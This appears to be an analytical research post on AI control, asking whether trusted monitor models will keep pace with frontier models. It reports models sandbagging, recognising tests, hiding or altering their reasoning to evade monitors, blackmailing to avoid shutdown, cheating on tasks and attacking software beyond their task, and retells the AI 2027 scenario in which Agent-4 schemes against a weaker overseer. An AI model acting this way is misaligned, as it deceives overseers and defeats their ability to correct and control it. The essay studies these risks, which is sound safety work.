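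Training a model on a task before testing it helps most when the test measures knowledge or reasoning. It suits DeepMind's tests less well, because training a model to get past monitors teaches it the skill the developer hoped it lacked. An awareness test is also supposed to measure whether the model notices something by itself, and it cannot measure that once the model has practised.

Testers can also compare models with each other. In a 2024 post about possible safety cases, Anthropic proposed running each test on several sizes of a model and looking for a sudden drop in performance as size increases, which could be a sign of sandbagging. Google's results show a similar drop between generations, with Gemini 3 Pro doing much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on "oversight pattern". Noise or a change of approach could explain the drop just as well as sandbagging, and Google found no sandbagging when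 it ran automated checks and read transcripts. But in some transcripts the model recognised that its surroundings were artificial. A model that recognises a test already has part of what it needs to sandbag one, so the 2023 reply is weaker for today's models than it was for GPT-4.

#### The line may be blurred

*Untrusted monitoring is default, trusted monitoring is not* predicts that companies may never declare a first untrusted model. The relevant abilities also seem to come in degrees. Barrett and colleagues conclude from the research DeepMind cited that situational awareness is a matter of degree, and that nobody has established how much of it is dangerous.

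The pass marks are arbitrary, as Phuong and colleagues admit. The best model of 2025 passed three awareness tests, but it would have passed four with a 10% pass mark and two with a 40% mark. The best stealth result could have ranged from one to three out of five, depending on the pass mark. These changes would not have altered their verdict, because every figure was far below the limit. But the choice of pass mark could change the verdict for a model that passed eight awareness tests and three stealth tests.

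The line also depends on how the model is deployed. A model that is too weak to scheme when each conversation starts afresh may be able to do so once it has a memory, access to internal documents and weeks of work on one project. A company might then reasonably trust it only in the first setting.

Recent results, however, look less gradual than this suggests. Three awareness scores went from almost nothing to almost 100% in one release, and the "cover your tracks" score went from 18 to 65 between two versions of Gemini 2.5. If single abilities jump like this, a company's models could go from clearly below the line to clearly above it within one or two releases, and the blurred region would be short.

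Capability still limits which models can be trusted, even if there is no sharp cutoff. If the chance that a model can scheme rises slowly from 1% to 50% over several generations, people will disagree about which model was the last trusted one, but they will agree that the newest can't be trusted on the grounds that it is unable to scheme. Without a sharp cutoff, companies with different tolerance for risk will stop trusting new models at different points, and a company under pressure can usually find a reason to stop later.

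#### Other evidence may raise the ceiling

A model that is able to scheme may have no wish to. The chance that it is scheming has two parts:

P(scheming) = P(able to scheme) × P(scheming, if able).

Inability tests can lower only the probability that a model is able to scheme, not the probability that it would scheme if able. If a model is 50% likely to be able to scheme, a company with a 1% limit on the overall probability of scheming needs evidence that brings the second probability down to 2%. Once the model is certainly able to scheme, the second probability has to be 1% or less. Any method that could establish this would allow more capable models to be trusted, perhaps much more capable ones.

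Tests of inclination are the most developed candidate. Researchers put a model in simulated situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in around 2–3% of scenarios, rising to as much as 8% when the system running the scenarios tries to provoke it. A model can also misbehave out of confusion or excessive zeal, so these rates are not the chance that Gemini is a schemer. A rate of zero wouldn't rule out scheming either, because Gemini sometimes recognised the scenarios as tests and then usually behaved more safely, which a schemer would also do. Companies can run such tests today, but the tests are better at finding bad behaviour than at proving its absence.

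Reading a model's goals from its internal workings would avoid that problem. In Anthropic's sketch of this approach, researchers would break the model's internal activity into a large set of recognisable features and pick out those connected with deception or harmful plans. They would test the method on models they had deliberately made misaligned, checking whether the features activated each time such a model misbehaved. They would also manipulate features connected with truth, so that the model treated a test as real, unmonitored use, and see whether its behaviour changed. The method was still a research plan in 2024. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and Anthropic said that none of its sketches fully succeeded.

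Researchers can also use deliberately misaligned models to test auditors. If an audit team finds the hidden problem in such a model, then finding no problem in a real model is stronger evidence that it has none. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) combined trials of this kind with an audit of its model's goals and the claim that the model was weak at deception on complex tasks. This approach is the most practical of those discussed, since a company has already used it, but Anthropic's argument still depended partly on the model's limited abilities, and Anthropic was not highly confident that its tests had brought out those abilities in full. The trials also show only that auditors can catch the kinds of misalignment that researchers know how to create.

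Under Google's 2026 framework, a model that has reached the stealth and awareness level can still be acceptable if the company judges it very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. The framework does not specify how much evidence that judgement requires.

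## The argument that the gap stays roughly fixed

If evidence about a model's inclinations can stand in for evidence that it is weak, the trust ceiling can rise, and it might rise as fast as the frontier does. The case for expecting this has four premises:

1. Today's frontier model is next year's older model, so the pool of possible monitors improves at the frontier's pace.
2. The evidence for trusting models improves too, so newer models keep joining the trusted ones.
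3. Developers can make a trusted model better at checking without making it better at scheming, through more computation, tools and specialised training.
4. Companies release models often and in small steps, so a monitor never faces a model far beyond the previous one.

If all four hold, the best trusted model trails the frontier by a roughly constant lag. If frontier task lengths also keep doubling at a steady pace, the ratio between the task lengths the two models can handle stays constant too. This is compatible with Ryan Greenblatt's prediction in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* that the best trusted models would become much more capable than the models of the time, though he found it plausible that they wouldn't.

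### A steady supply of older models

Newer models overtake every frontier model within months, and the old ones lose no ability in the process. Cost could still have spoiled the supply of monitors, because a model that reads everything another model writes has to be cheap. But cheap models have improved quickly as well. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Redwood Research found that task lengths doubled about every three months even among models that met its strictest cost limits. (Its caveat is that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make them look more affordable than they are.)

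These figures describe candidates, and a company can use only the candidates it trusts. If models become available as monitors after L months, then

ability of the best trusted model = min(ability of the frontier L months ago, trust ceiling).

While the older frontier model is below the ceiling, the lag is L. Once that model exceeds the ceiling, the gap can grow even though the first premise is true.

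An older model does have one kind of evidence in its favour, a longer record of use. If reviewers have found no sabotage in a million sessions, then by a standard statistical rule the rate of sabotage is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. This holds only if reviewers would have recognised sabotage and future sessions will resemble past ones. Both assumptions are reasonable for honest mistakes. But a scheming model would try to avoid detection and might wait for an unusual session, so a clean record is much weaker evidence against scheming than the 3-in-a-million figure implies.

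### Whether the evidence for trust keeps up

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that models had become more aligned as they became more capable, on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. But he thought alignment was not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. He also warned that if models did become schemers, people would struggle even to measure their alignment, because models already know so much about their situation.

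Some test results support the optimism. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It also found that both refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models. However, Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. UK AISI also could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

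#### The argument from readable reasoning

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives a more theoretical reason to worry less. Its main example is DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model that reasons at length. R1 has extensive knowledge of how developers train AI, has room in its reasoning to plan against them, and sometimes exploits flaws in its tasks to collect reward. Its reasoning text nevertheless shows no trace of scheming in ordinary training tasks, though someone who heard that description in 2022 might well have expected it to scheme. The same is true of R1-Zero, a version whose developers put no pressure on the reasoning text to look harmless.

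The essay attributes this mainly to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text. Reinforcement learning then adds so little that a few megabytes of transcripts can teach the pretrained model to reason the same way, compared with terabytes for the model's weights. The model's reasoning therefore stays fairly close to how a person would solve the problem, and people working hard on a mathematics problem are rarely scheming against the person who set it. The same weights produce both the model's reasoning and its answers, so if one is benign, the other probably is too. Reinforcement learning could still push a model towards scheming, but most of it teaches techniques for particular tasks. A model usually can't guess how its developers will score it, so it gains more by working on the task than by trying to guess.

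Because of these considerations, the essay estimates about a 15% chance, down from about 25%, that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold will be schemers, allowing for whatever countermeasures developers take.

That is a real reduction, but a company would need a much larger one before it could call such a model trusted. Going from 25% to 15% cuts the odds by a factor of about 1.9. Getting from 15% to the 1% limit in the earlier example requires cutting them by a further factor of 17, which would take four or five more independent pieces of evidence as strong as this one. The essay calls 15% high and supports a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

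One commenter disputed the essay's facts, writing that an OpenAI model in one study had reasoned at great length about what would earn it reward, and that its text had become harder to read as reinforcement learning went on. The author replied that the tasks in question pointed the model towards scheming-related behaviour. The commenter also gave a different explanation for R1's clean record, which was that R1 has no hidden long-term goals because developers had not yet trained models much on long tasks. If so, the record is weak evidence about newer models, which developers do train for work lasting many hours.

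The essay claims that its reasons would partly hold even if models did much of their reasoning without writing it down, and some of them would. The same weights would still produce both the answers and the reasoning, and reinforcement learning would still mostly teach technique. The influence of human text is more likely to weaken, because a model that thinks in words has to express each step in language it learned largely from people, and a model that reasons for thousands of steps without words doesn't have that constraint. The essay expresses uncertainty about how long the constraint will last. It gives an 80% chance that people could rewrite a current model's reasoning in readable form about every thousand steps and still get high performance, but only a 50% chance for the first AI that speeds up safety research tenfold.

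People know that R1's reasoning contains no plots because they have read it. With a model that did not write out its reasoning, they could not check and would have to assume that the same explanations still apply. Taylor and colleagues found in December 2026 that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the team had expected. The argument may therefore lose its evidence just as companies need to apply it to stronger models.

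A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when it is readable. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said the attack would harm real people. This does not amount to scheming, but a monitor that accepted the model's stated reasons would have misjudged what it was doing.

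#### Tests that wear out

Trust in newer models also depends on behavioural tests, which better models recognise more easily. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that a test one generation took for real may look artificial to the next, because newer models are better at spotting inconsistencies in made-up data. According to Anthropic's figures, the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 indicated in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

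Testers mostly detect a model's awareness that it is being tested by reading its chain of thought. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for scheming, expects more capable models to be better at concealing this awareness. If that is right, a fall in the number of models that mention being tested could mean that more models are concealing their awareness.

The best evidence on the other side is a study, described by OpenAI, of models that do a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how somebody will judge them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one would fear. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to compare them. That is useful to a company choosing between two monitors, but it doesn't establish that the better one has a 1% chance of scheming.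 The study also concerned ordinary warnings, which a schemer would have no particular reason to ignore.

Test results also mainly cover problems people already know about. Anthropic (2026) amended its April risk assessment of Mythos Preview to clarify that certain passages concerned failures similar to those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks.

For the lag to stay constant, the evidence that models can be trusted has to improve without taking longer to gather. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and needs six months to establish trust in the first one. If each later model takes one month longer than the one before, the company gains a trusted model only every four months. Its newest trusted model is six months old at the start and twelve months old two years later. The company's methods may have improved throughout, but the difficulty of assessing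 its models grew slightly faster.

### More checking from the same model

A company that can't yet trust a newer model can try to get better monitoring from the trusted model it already has. It can run that model several times on each session, let it reason for longer, give it tools for running code, or train it on examples of flawed work.

Falling prices make repeated checking attractive. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents. The rate of decline ranges from 7-fold a year on some game puzzles to 19-fold on some mathematics. Earlier estimates vary more. *The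 Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

Falling prices would probably help a trusted monitor less than the headline figure suggests. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A trusted monitor trails the frontier, so the fastest price cuts at its level of capability may already be over.

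The savings also depend on switching models. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Pplware's Portuguese summary of Epoch AI's full study, explains that the calculation always picks the cheapest model that reaches the score. A company that trusted o3 would still have to establish that it can trust Luna before switching to it. This may be fairly easy if the company trusts models because they are unable to cause harm, since a cheap model with similar scores may have similar limits, though science and chess benchmarks don't measure stealth. It is harder if the developer trained the cheap model on the output of a large untrusted one, because the cheap model may have learned the same faults.

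The amount of work to check is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the amount of work grew as fast as that capacity while the cost of checking fell 13-fold, checking everything once would cost about a third as much as the year before. If the cost of checking fell only 4.7-fold, the total cost would hardly change.

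Suppose a company does save money and spends it on reading each session more often. Let b be the share of flaws that the monitor can't understand however often it looks, p the chance that it spots any other flaw in one reading, and n the number of readings. If the readings are independent,

detection = (1 − b) × (1 − (1 − p)^n).

Suppose, for illustration, that the trusted model can't catch 30% of flaws however often it reads the code (b), and that each reading has a 50% chance of catching any other flaw (p). One reading then catches 35% of flaws. A 13-fold fall in cost pays for 13 readings, which catch almost 70%. Another 13-fold fall pays for 169 readings, which still catch only about 70%. More readings catch flaws that a single reading misses by chance, but they don't reduce b. If a stronger untrusted model writes code that raises b to 60%, no number of readings will catch more than 40%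 of flaws.

False alarms also add up. If each reading wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions and one flag is enough to alert a person, 13 independent readings together flag 12% of them. People have to review those sessions, and their time hasn't become 13 times cheaper. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly argued that completing real work also takes retries, verification and a person's approval. The reader called the cost of these steps "the price of trust" and said it probably falls much more slowly.

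Letting the monitor reason for longer could reduce b, because it may understand some flaws only with more reasoning. But longer reasoning improves other abilities too. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reasons for longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, was much better at hiding evidence of its actions. A company that trusts a model because the model failed stealth tests should therefore repeat those tests, allowing the model as much reasoning as it will use as a monitor.

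Tools and specialised training fit the premise better. A tool that runs a program and reports what it changed helps a reviewer a great deal but doesn't much help a schemer plan ahead. Training a monitor on well-hidden flaws is less one-sided, because it also teaches the monitor which flaws are easy to miss. The company can limit that risk by letting the monitor only read and raise alerts. The monitor could still stay silent on purpose, which takes little skill, so the company would need to retest the specialised version. How much any of this helps against stronger models has to be measured, which researchers do by pairing monitors and agents of different abilities.

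### Small steps add up

In a reply about AI 2027, a scenario in which automated AI research quickly produces far stronger models, Barak argued that progress would be gradual. He thought the scenario's timelines were too aggressive and expected progress to continue along METR's trend rather than explode. He expected several companies to train and release models quickly, with each model differing less dramatically from the one before it. If developers did their job well, each would also be more aligned. Barak agreed that a world with no competition, in which a company used its models only internally, would be risky.

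A member of the AI 2027 team answered that tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others. Models could therefore seem more aligned with every release while the kinds of misalignment nobody can test for got worse. This objection applies even if Barak is right about the size of the steps.

Small steps between models also don't stop the gap from growing if the company keeps the same monitor. Suppose the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months and a company releases eight models a year. Each model can then handle tasks about 25% longer than its predecessor could. After a year, the newest can handle tasks almost six times as long as the starting model could, and the gap between it and a monitor chosen at the start has grown by the same factor.

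Small steps help most if trust passes from model to model. The current trusted model checks a slightly stronger successor, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next one. Each check is easier than a check across a large gap, but more checks are needed. If each check has a 2% chance of admitting a schemer, the chance of admitting at least one is 15% after eight releases and 28% after sixteen. The mistakes may also compound, because an admitted schemer helps decide which models to admit next.

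Frequent releases also make monitoring harder. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI analysed public descriptions of AI companies' oversight, as reported in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. They found that when a company swaps in a new model, the monitor keeps evaluating it against the old one until someone updates the rules. With eight releases a year, the rules go out of date eight times.

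The steps have not always been small. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke UK AISI's earlier trends for cyber tasks by an unknown amount. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without UK AISI's cap on the text they could process, the models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a time horizon. Most releases may still be incremental, but one large jump can leave a monitor much less capable than the model it monitors.

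### When the best models monitor each other

Companies often use one frontier model to monitor another, as OpenAI does, and this seems to support the claim that the gap stays fixed, or even that there is no gap. When the monitor is as capable as the model it reviews, the gap in general capability is zero, and a company can keep it at zero by upgrading both models together.

But the gap closes in this case because the company no longer requires the monitor to be trusted. In his post on Windows on Theory, Barak wrote that people can use models to monitor other models because they don't see very significant scheming or collusion. This is evidence about the models' inclinations, and if it were strong enough, the frontier model would count as trusted and there would be no gap. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it could not yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm, which suggests that the evidence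 isn't that strong yet.

The arrangement may still be the best one available. A strong monitor catches mistakes and overeager behaviour that a weak one would miss, and those are most of what OpenAI has found. But the monitor and the agent may share a fault. If a model has a 15% chance of being a schemer and a copy of it does the monitoring, the chance that both are schemers is also about 15%. For two models with fully independent faults, each with that 15% chance, it would be about 2%, though models with similar training are unlikely to be that independent.

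OpenAI also has older models review each session. If it trusts any of them for reasons that don't apply to the newest model, the fixed-gap argument is about the capability gap between that older model and the newest one. Using a frontier model as the main monitor doesn't change that gap.

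## The argument that the gap widens

A constant lag requires companies to keep replacing their trusted model with a newer one. People who expect the gap to widen think that this replacement will stop, or at least slow down, while the frontier carries on. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. People trust models mainly because those models are unable to scheme.
2. That inability runs out at a roughly fixed level of capability.
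3. Frontier models keep getting more capable.
4. No other evidence raises the trust ceiling fast enough to make up for this.

*GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) considers what Google DeepMind could do once its trusted models lag too far behind to help.

### A fixed ceiling and a moving frontier

In symbols, with F(t) for the frontier's capability in month t, L for the lag in months and C for the trust ceiling, the best trusted model's capability is

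T(t) = min(F(t − L), C).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier starts at 100 points and gains 10 a month, and that trusted models lag it by 6 months and have a ceiling of 130. The ceiling has no effect for the first nine months, when the trusted model is always the frontier model of six months earlier and the gap stays at 60 points. In month 9 the trusted model reaches 130 and stops there, and the gap then grows by 10 points a month.

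| Month | Frontier | Trusted model, fixed ceiling | Gap | Trusted model, ceiling rising by 5 a month | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 160 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 9 | 190 | 130 | 60 | 130 | 60 |
| 12 | 220 | 130 | 90 | 145 | 75 |
| 18 | 280 | 130 | 150 | 175 | 105 |
| 24 | 340 | 130 | 210 | 205 | 135 |

Someone who looked only at the first nine months would have good evidence for a fixed gap but would be wrong about month 12. A steady lag in the past is therefore weak evidence about whether there is a ceiling ahead.

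The last two columns show what happens if researchers get better at establishing trust and the ceiling rises by 5 points a month from month 9. The gap still widens, but half as fast. If the ceiling rose by 10 points a month, as fast as the frontier, the gap would stay at 60. People who expect a fixed gap can therefore agree with people who expect a widening one that inability will stop being available as evidence of trustworthiness and that other evidence will partly replace it, while disagreeing about how fast the ceiling will rise.

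The gap could change suddenly. The models that the company couldn't trust in months 10 to 18 still exist, so if somebody in month 24 found a dependable way to read a model's goals, the company could immediately trust a model at 280 points, and the gap would drop from 210 to 60.

### Greenblatt's forecast

In *AIs at the current capability level may be important* (May 2025), Greenblatt predicted that the best trusted models of the future would be a lot more capable than the models of May 2025. But he found it plausible that they would be only about as capable, "especially in short timelines", meaning if dangerously powerful AI arrives soon.

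He didn't explain why short timelines matter, but a possible reason follows from the ceiling model. Suppose the frontier in the example gains 20 points a month instead of 10, while the ceiling still rises by 5 a month once the trusted model reaches it. The frontier gets to 340 in month 12 instead of month 24. The ceiling is then only about 153, compared with 205 in the slower case, because researchers have had fewer months to raise it.

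Greenblatt mainly argued that safety research on the models of 2025 would keep its value. If future trusted models are no better than those, researchers can already practice with models as capable as the trusted ones they will use later. Some experiments also need a model that isn't working against the researchers. For example, researchers might train a hidden fault into a model and check whether their detection method can tell the altered model from the original. The experiment is worthless if the original was already misaligned. Detecting sandbagging by comparing models of different sizes also requires trusted models, since the trend has to start from models whose results people believe.

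This complicates the fourth premise, because researchers need trusted models to develop the methods that would let them trust stronger ones. If the ceiling is low, they have to develop those methods on weak models and hope they also work on stronger ones.

Greenblatt gave another reason, unrelated to trust, why weak models might stay important. Once AI does most of the work of research, the main constraint may be computing power for experiments. He imagined an experiment that takes a million runs of a model, which an AI researcher uses a thousand runs to set up. Spending ten times as much AI labour on the set-up would be worthwhile if the experiment could then use a model 100 times cheaper to run. By his figures, the total cost would fall about 50-fold. So if safety researchers in 2028 still use models as capable as those of 2025, that alone won't show that the ceiling held.

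### The models of late 2026 against that baseline

METR estimates that the length of tasks models can handle has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that rate held over the nineteen months since Greenblatt's post, the best models can now handle tasks about 20 times as long as those of May 2025 could. With METR's slower and faster estimates, the figure is 8 or 86 times. A company that trusted nothing newer than the 2025 models would be using them to monitor models that can handle these much longer tasks.

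Since then, more capable models have come to count as trusted by at least one company's standard. In February 2026, Google DeepMind still judged Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert level for stealth and situational awareness. At the 131-day doubling pace, a frontier model of that date could handle tasks about four times as long as one from May 2025. Readers who accept Google's tests therefore have good reason to conclude that Greenblatt's prediction was on course at that point, though those who side with the outside reviewers of an earlier version have less.

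Since February, newer models have gained abilities that the inability argument assumes they lack. Shlegeris's original argument was about what a model can work out without writing anything down, which UK AISI measures with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the institute's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model might be good at mathematics and poor at strategy, but a tester could no longer assume that a model must write down any long plan.

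Models have also become better at controlling the reasoning they do write out. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a test by OpenAI and several universities of how often models could alter their reasoning text when told to. Thirteen models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, on reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. GPT-5.5 was a stronger model than o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it scored lower than some of the older thirteen. This counts against a simple version of the second premise. If an ability can stay almost absent through several generations and then appear in two, it may be hard to tell from any general measure of capability when models will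 gain it.

Anthropic's assessments have become less favourable over the same period. In the company's pilot risk report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that its models of summer 2025 carried a very low, though not negligible, risk of misaligned actions that contribute to catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. If evidence of trustworthiness had kept pace with the frontier, the rating could have stayed where it was. The ratings are qualitative, though, and they cover a model's capabilities and the company's safeguards as well as the model's trustworthiness.

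Axios also reports that Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model and which it did not plan to release. The company was not slowing development broadly. For a monitor inside the company, F is the capability of the strongest model staff are running, so withholding a model from the public doesn't narrow the gap.

### Agent-3 and Agent-4

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which the gap between monitor and model becomes too wide. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each generation of its models to build the next.

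Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and helps build Agent-3, which is running by March. Agent-3 reasons in a new way, passing long lists of numbers back to itself instead of writing text. These lists carry far more information than text, but people can't read them. People need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work, so OpenBrain has Agent-2 and other weaker models monitor it. This makes the work manageable, but the supervisors are less intelligent than the model they supervise.

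The company then tries to find out whether Agent-3 is aligned, and the results are inconclusive. Its behaviour fits a model that has absorbed the company's rules, one that will act differently when circumstances change, or one that is biding its time. Without specific evidence of a problem, most staff who know about the model decide it is fine. The company then has Agent-3 work on aligning and testing its successor, and by September it is overseeing Agent-4.

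The staff in the story are partly right. Agent-3 tells people what they want to hear but isn't plotting against them, whereas Agent-4 is. Agent-3 can't follow Agent-4's internal language, and Agent-4 is much more capable and knows what looks good to its overseer. Agent-3's tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them as tests. Agent-3 also gives little thought to whether people are accurately informed.

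Even so, the weaker Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been putting some of its ability into doing them badly. Detectors that read Agent-4's internal activity also raise alarms about deception and takeover. But the detectors are known to give false alarms, and each oddity has an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even a less capable one. Company leaders hesitate because a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

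The widening gap in this scenario depends mostly on the third and fourth of the four premises. OpenBrain trusts Agent-3 because of how it behaves, not because it is too weak to scheme, and no ceiling stops the company from making a newer model the overseer. In the formula, the trusted model is still F(t − L), with a lag of about six months. The gap widens because the frontier speeds up. By June the company is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month, so six months of lag contain several years of ordinary progress. The scenario is therefore a poor illustration of a fixed ceiling, but it gives a reason not to be reassured by a fixed lag.

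The fourth premise applies because nobody can read the models' reasoning. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no leading company used unreadable reasoning in its best models. They added that if the first models to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be more optimistic.

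It is unclear how far real models have moved in that direction. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, a Romanian report, covers a claim by the news site The Information that OpenAI had improved its latest model, Astra, with a technique that may also make its reasoning less visible. OpenAI disputed this, acknowledging that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but denying that it had aimed for that. This is well short of Agent-3, whose overseers had no text to read.

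AI 2027 is weak evidence because it is a scenario, and Agent-4 schemes because it was written that way. AI 2027 also states that its uncertainty increases substantially for events after 2026. It does show that a company could replace its monitor with every generation, as the fixed-gap argument recommends, and still end up with a monitor that can't do the job.

### The ceiling can also fall

The table assumes that a trusted model stays trusted. But trust depends on evidence, and evidence can turn out to be wrong.

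Suppose the ceiling rises by 5 points a month because the company has a new method of auditing models. In month 24 its trusted model is at 205 and the gap is 135. Then somebody discovers that the method misses a common kind of misalignment. The company has to go back to the last model it trusted because of its weakness, at 130 points, and the gap jumps to 210. The company also has to recheck everything the newer model approved.

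Researchers keep finding kinds of misbehaviour that earlier work had not reported. In 2025, a team that included Anthropic researchers reported that models from across the industry would, in experimental scenarios, blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) described four more failures, in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. An auditor who had cleared a model of blackmail would not necessarily have learned anything about the other four.

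Bad news lowers the ceiling only if it is worse than people had allowed for. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found some of what Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 rather alarming, but on balance he became slightly more optimistic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. A company that sets its ceiling with a margin for undiscovered faults will have fewer unpleasant surprises, but its monitor will be weaker from the start.

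Finding such faults also depends on good records. Greenblatt led an investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote afterwards that the work would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). If models write down less of their reasoning, later audits will miss more mistaken judgements of trust.

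### Could other evidence raise the ceiling fast enough?

Critics of the fourth premise can point out that models' inclinations don't seem to get worse as the models become more capable. UK AISI tested how often five frontier models broke the rules in cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, but that the institute found no clear link with capability. Mythos Preview, the stronger of Anthropic's two models, cheated least. UK AISI concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. If so, developers could in principle make a very capable model with good inclinations, and there would be no fixed level of capability above which models can't be trusted.

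That helps to explain how a trustworthy model might come about. People still have to know that they have one, and they can't learn that from a cheating rate. Asking the models doesn't help much either, because they called their own behaviour wrong less than half the time.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but OpenAI also found its reasoning harder to monitor, which might have reduced the number of warnings too. In a separate UK AISI simulation, Astra went beyond its task and completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, up from 6.3% for its predecessor. This happened far less often when the testers stated the limits of the task more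 explicitly. Part of the increase may be due to skill, since a weaker model that tried the same attack would have failed more often.

More promisingly, readable reasoning may be partly a choice. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI research found that models become less transparent because of their design, training methods and the wish to save computing power, as well as their rising capability. Earlier OpenAI work found that a fairly small model that reasons at length in writing can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and is easier to oversee. A company could therefore raise the limit on how capable its trusted models can be by paying for more computation, without any scientific breakthrough, though monitoring would become slower and more expensive.

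So far, OpenAI's releases have gone the other way. thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. UK AISI warned in May that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened, and its December results fit that warning.

It would also help if companies did not need to trust a model completely. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a spectrum from treating a model as a worst-case schemer to deferring to it fully. Each use of a model then has its own ceiling, so a single C is too simple. One reader of *AIs at the current capability level may be important* similarly asked about larger models confined to a single task, which might need less trust. Confining a monitor helps less than one would hope, because even a tightly confined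 monitor can do damage by staying silent.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is the most developed attempt to justify trusting a model for reasons other than weakness. It rests on three claims: that experience with earlier models and Anthropic's training methods make dangerous goals unlikely to begin with, that an alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals, and that the model cannot undermine that assessment.

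The last of these is also an inability argument. It is easier to satisfy than the original one, since a model may be capable of some scheming and still be unable to fool a thorough audit. Anthropic's approach can therefore treat more capable models as trusted than a test of weakness alone would. But it too stops working once models can fool the audit. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on real internal transcripts, and intends to keep several parallel lines of argument.

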